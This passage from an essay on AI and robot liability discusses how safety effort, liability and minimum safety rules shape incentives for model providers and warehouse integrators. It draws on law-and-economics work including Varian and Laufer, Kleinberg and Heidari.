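The court also has to choose a sensible standard, but for a new kind of robot it may have little idea how many pictures a careful provider would use. If it requires too few, the provider has no reason to use more. A provider that meets the standard also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to consider whether to supply robots for such risky work at all.

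Calabresi thought liability for negligence was so ineffective that he called it "absurd". Posner replied that Calabresi offered no better system and judged the existing one without studying how it worked.

### Total effort, weakest party or best party

Whether one company or all of them should face liability also depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three ways this can happen. Two parties choose efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is one of the formulas below. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is *P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

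| What safety depends on | Formula for *F* | Who sets the level of safety without liability | A matching robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | The party with the most to gain per dollar, *v*/*c*, which does all the work | Collecting pictures of awkward stacks to test the model |
| The weakest party | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | The party with the least to gain per dollar | Passing a near-miss report from the warehouse through the integrator to the provider |
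| The best party | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | The party with the most to gain per dollar, which does all the work | Finding a correction for a known fault in the model |

Every picture counts toward the same total, whichever company takes it, so each company is tempted to leave the job to the others. The company that does take the pictures takes too few, because it ignores what the others gain from them. An integrator with a lot to lose might also end up taking all the pictures, even though the provider could have done so for half the price.

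Calabresi's approach fits this task well. Varian shows that the party with the lowest cost of effort will put in the right amount if it is charged for everyone else's losses. He adds, citing the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell, that the least-cost avoider idea is correct only in rather special circumstances, and that total effort is one of them.

A near-miss report gets through only if every company does its part. If the warehouse writes careful reports and the integrator never forwards them, the warehouse has wasted its time and will probably stop. Making one company liable for everything therefore doesn't generally produce the right effort for these reports. Varian finds that a standard of care for each party can work, with liability for whichever party falls short. He also finds that systems that depend on every party become less reliable as more parties with different costs join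 them, which is a good reason not to route safety reports through another contractor.

Giving safety duties to a single company therefore suits some tasks better than others. It works well for testing and correction, which one capable company can do alone. Reporting depends on every company involved, so each needs a duty to report.

Extra safeguards can also weaken the incentive to spend on safety. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more backups can be less reliable because people rely on each other. A provider that knows an integrator will add a second AI model to check every plan may test its own model less. The two models may also make the same mistakes.

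The order of decisions matters too. Varian finds that when safety depends on total effort, a party that moves first can sometimes do nothing and force the other to do the work. Safety is then no higher than when both decide at once. A model provider normally moves first, because it trains the model before an integrator adapts it.

### When a weak safety rule makes matters worse

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this sequence with a regulator added. Their players are the regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. The last two correspond roughly to the provider and the integrator, and the game has four steps:

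1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist's share is *δ*.
3. The generalist brings the technology to safety level *β*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*β*₀².
4. The specialist raises it to *β*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)², and the finished product earns *rβ*₁.

If either company walks away, both earn nothing. Safer products earn more, so both companies have some reason to invest in safety even without a rule. The generalist chooses *β*₀ = *δr*/2*c*₀, and the specialist adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/2*c*₁.

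The table applies these formulas to a case in which *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* all equal 1 and the companies always split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required | Safety after the provider's work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the integrator | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 from the integrator | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
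| 0.5 from the provider | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the integrator | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule in the second row requires less safety than the companies were already achieving, but it still lowers safety. Without the rule, a provider that did nothing would have a product with a safety level of 0.25 and would lose revenue. With the rule, the provider can count on the integrator to raise that level to 0.4, so it gives up some revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work. In this case, any minimum between about 0.375 and 0.5 has that effect, and a lower minimum changes nothing.

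A strict rule on the integrator alone raises safety, but the provider does just enough to keep the integrator from pulling out of the deal and takes all the profit. When the regulator sets a minimum for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without rules. They need the rule to achieve this because, under an informal promise, the integrator would gain by doing less once the provider had finished its part.

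Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, at least one weak safety rule for the specialist would lower safety. They also find this effect in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety. But the effect can be small. In their worked example, where the companies renegotiate the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

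The model also leaves out injured workers, liability, competition between integrators, and the chance of getting away with breaking the rule, all of which matter in practice. Safety in the model is a single number that either company can raise. In a real warehouse, the provider can't clear a walkway, and an integrator may be unable to fix an AI model's poor judgement of stacks however much it spends.

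Tsoy adds competition and more detailed bargaining, and finds that minimum safety standards do not backfire. A minimum below what the firms would have achieved without it has no effect, and a higher one increases safety, though a very strict one may drive companies out of the market. The two models differ in how the downstream company reacts when the provider cuts back. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms pay for safety training until they reach the level they prefer, so they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. In the other model, the specialist adds a fixed amount unless a rule requires more.

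An integrator would behave more like Tsoy's firms if it could see a model's weaknesses and afford to correct them, but one with 20 employees and no test results from its provider probably couldn't. The warning about weak rules is therefore worth taking seriously for small integrators. It is relevant to the EU's coming AI requirements for machinery, which may not include Article 25's duty on suppliers to help.

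### Powerful providers and penniless integrators

The models give different results on bargaining power. In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power invests at least as much in safety as one with less, because it can charge for more of the value that a safer model creates. It may still spend too little, because its fees never capture all that its customers gain. It invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges for each use. Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, find that a larger revenue share for the generalist widens the range of rules that backfire.

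An integrator's lack of money is a clearer problem. Suppose it has $200,000 in assets and no insurance. It can lose at most $200,000, however large the worker's loss, so a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by ten percentage points saves it $20,000 on average. It will refuse to spend $40,000 on that precaution, even though the law makes it responsible for the full $900,000 loss.

Bargaining doesn't reliably solve this. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who work on a project one after another and can lose only a limited amount. Coase's result doesn't apply in this setting, so how the agents divide the gains affects how well they work.

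Joint and several liability would make a liable provider cover the other $700,000, which gives it a reason to ask whether its customers are careful and insured. Compulsory insurance could also help if the insurer checked the precautions. Taking the precaution cuts the integrator's expected losses from $135,000 to $45,000, and a matching cut in its premium would more than cover the precaution's $40,000 cost. If the insurer charges every integrator the same premium, the worker gets her money but the integrator has no more reason to be careful than before. The effectiveness of a legal duty to take the precaution before the robot enters service depends less on what the integrator owns, if somebody enforces the duty.

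### What happened when the rules changed

The theory needs evidence that companies respond to liability. Posner reports that a small but growing body of research supports the view that negligence liability reduces accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. Much of this research concerns car drivers, who act individually, so these studies offer little evidence about how to divide liability among the suppliers of a single product.

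The evidence on workplaces is less encouraging. Calabresi claimed that the move from negligence claims to workers' compensation made an "enormous" difference to the number of accidents. Posner finds it unclear whether the change had any systematic effect, and says it may have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful.

DuPont's retreat from the market for implant materials shows that product liability lawsuits can change what a component supplier is willing to sell. It doesn't show whether the suppliers that stayed spent more on safety.

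The cloud record suggests that providers will sometimes act without a court order, as Snowflake did with multi-factor authentication and Amazon did with its metadata service. Both companies acted only after criminals had taken data. Both had reputations to protect, and Amazon was also fighting lawsuits at the time, so it is impossible to say how much the threat of liability contributed.

Better evidence may come from the EU after August 2028, when Article 25 will apply to high-risk surgical robots but not to warehouse robots. Researchers could compare how much testing a model provider does for each, although hospitals and medical regulators would probably demand more testing for surgical robots even without Article 25.
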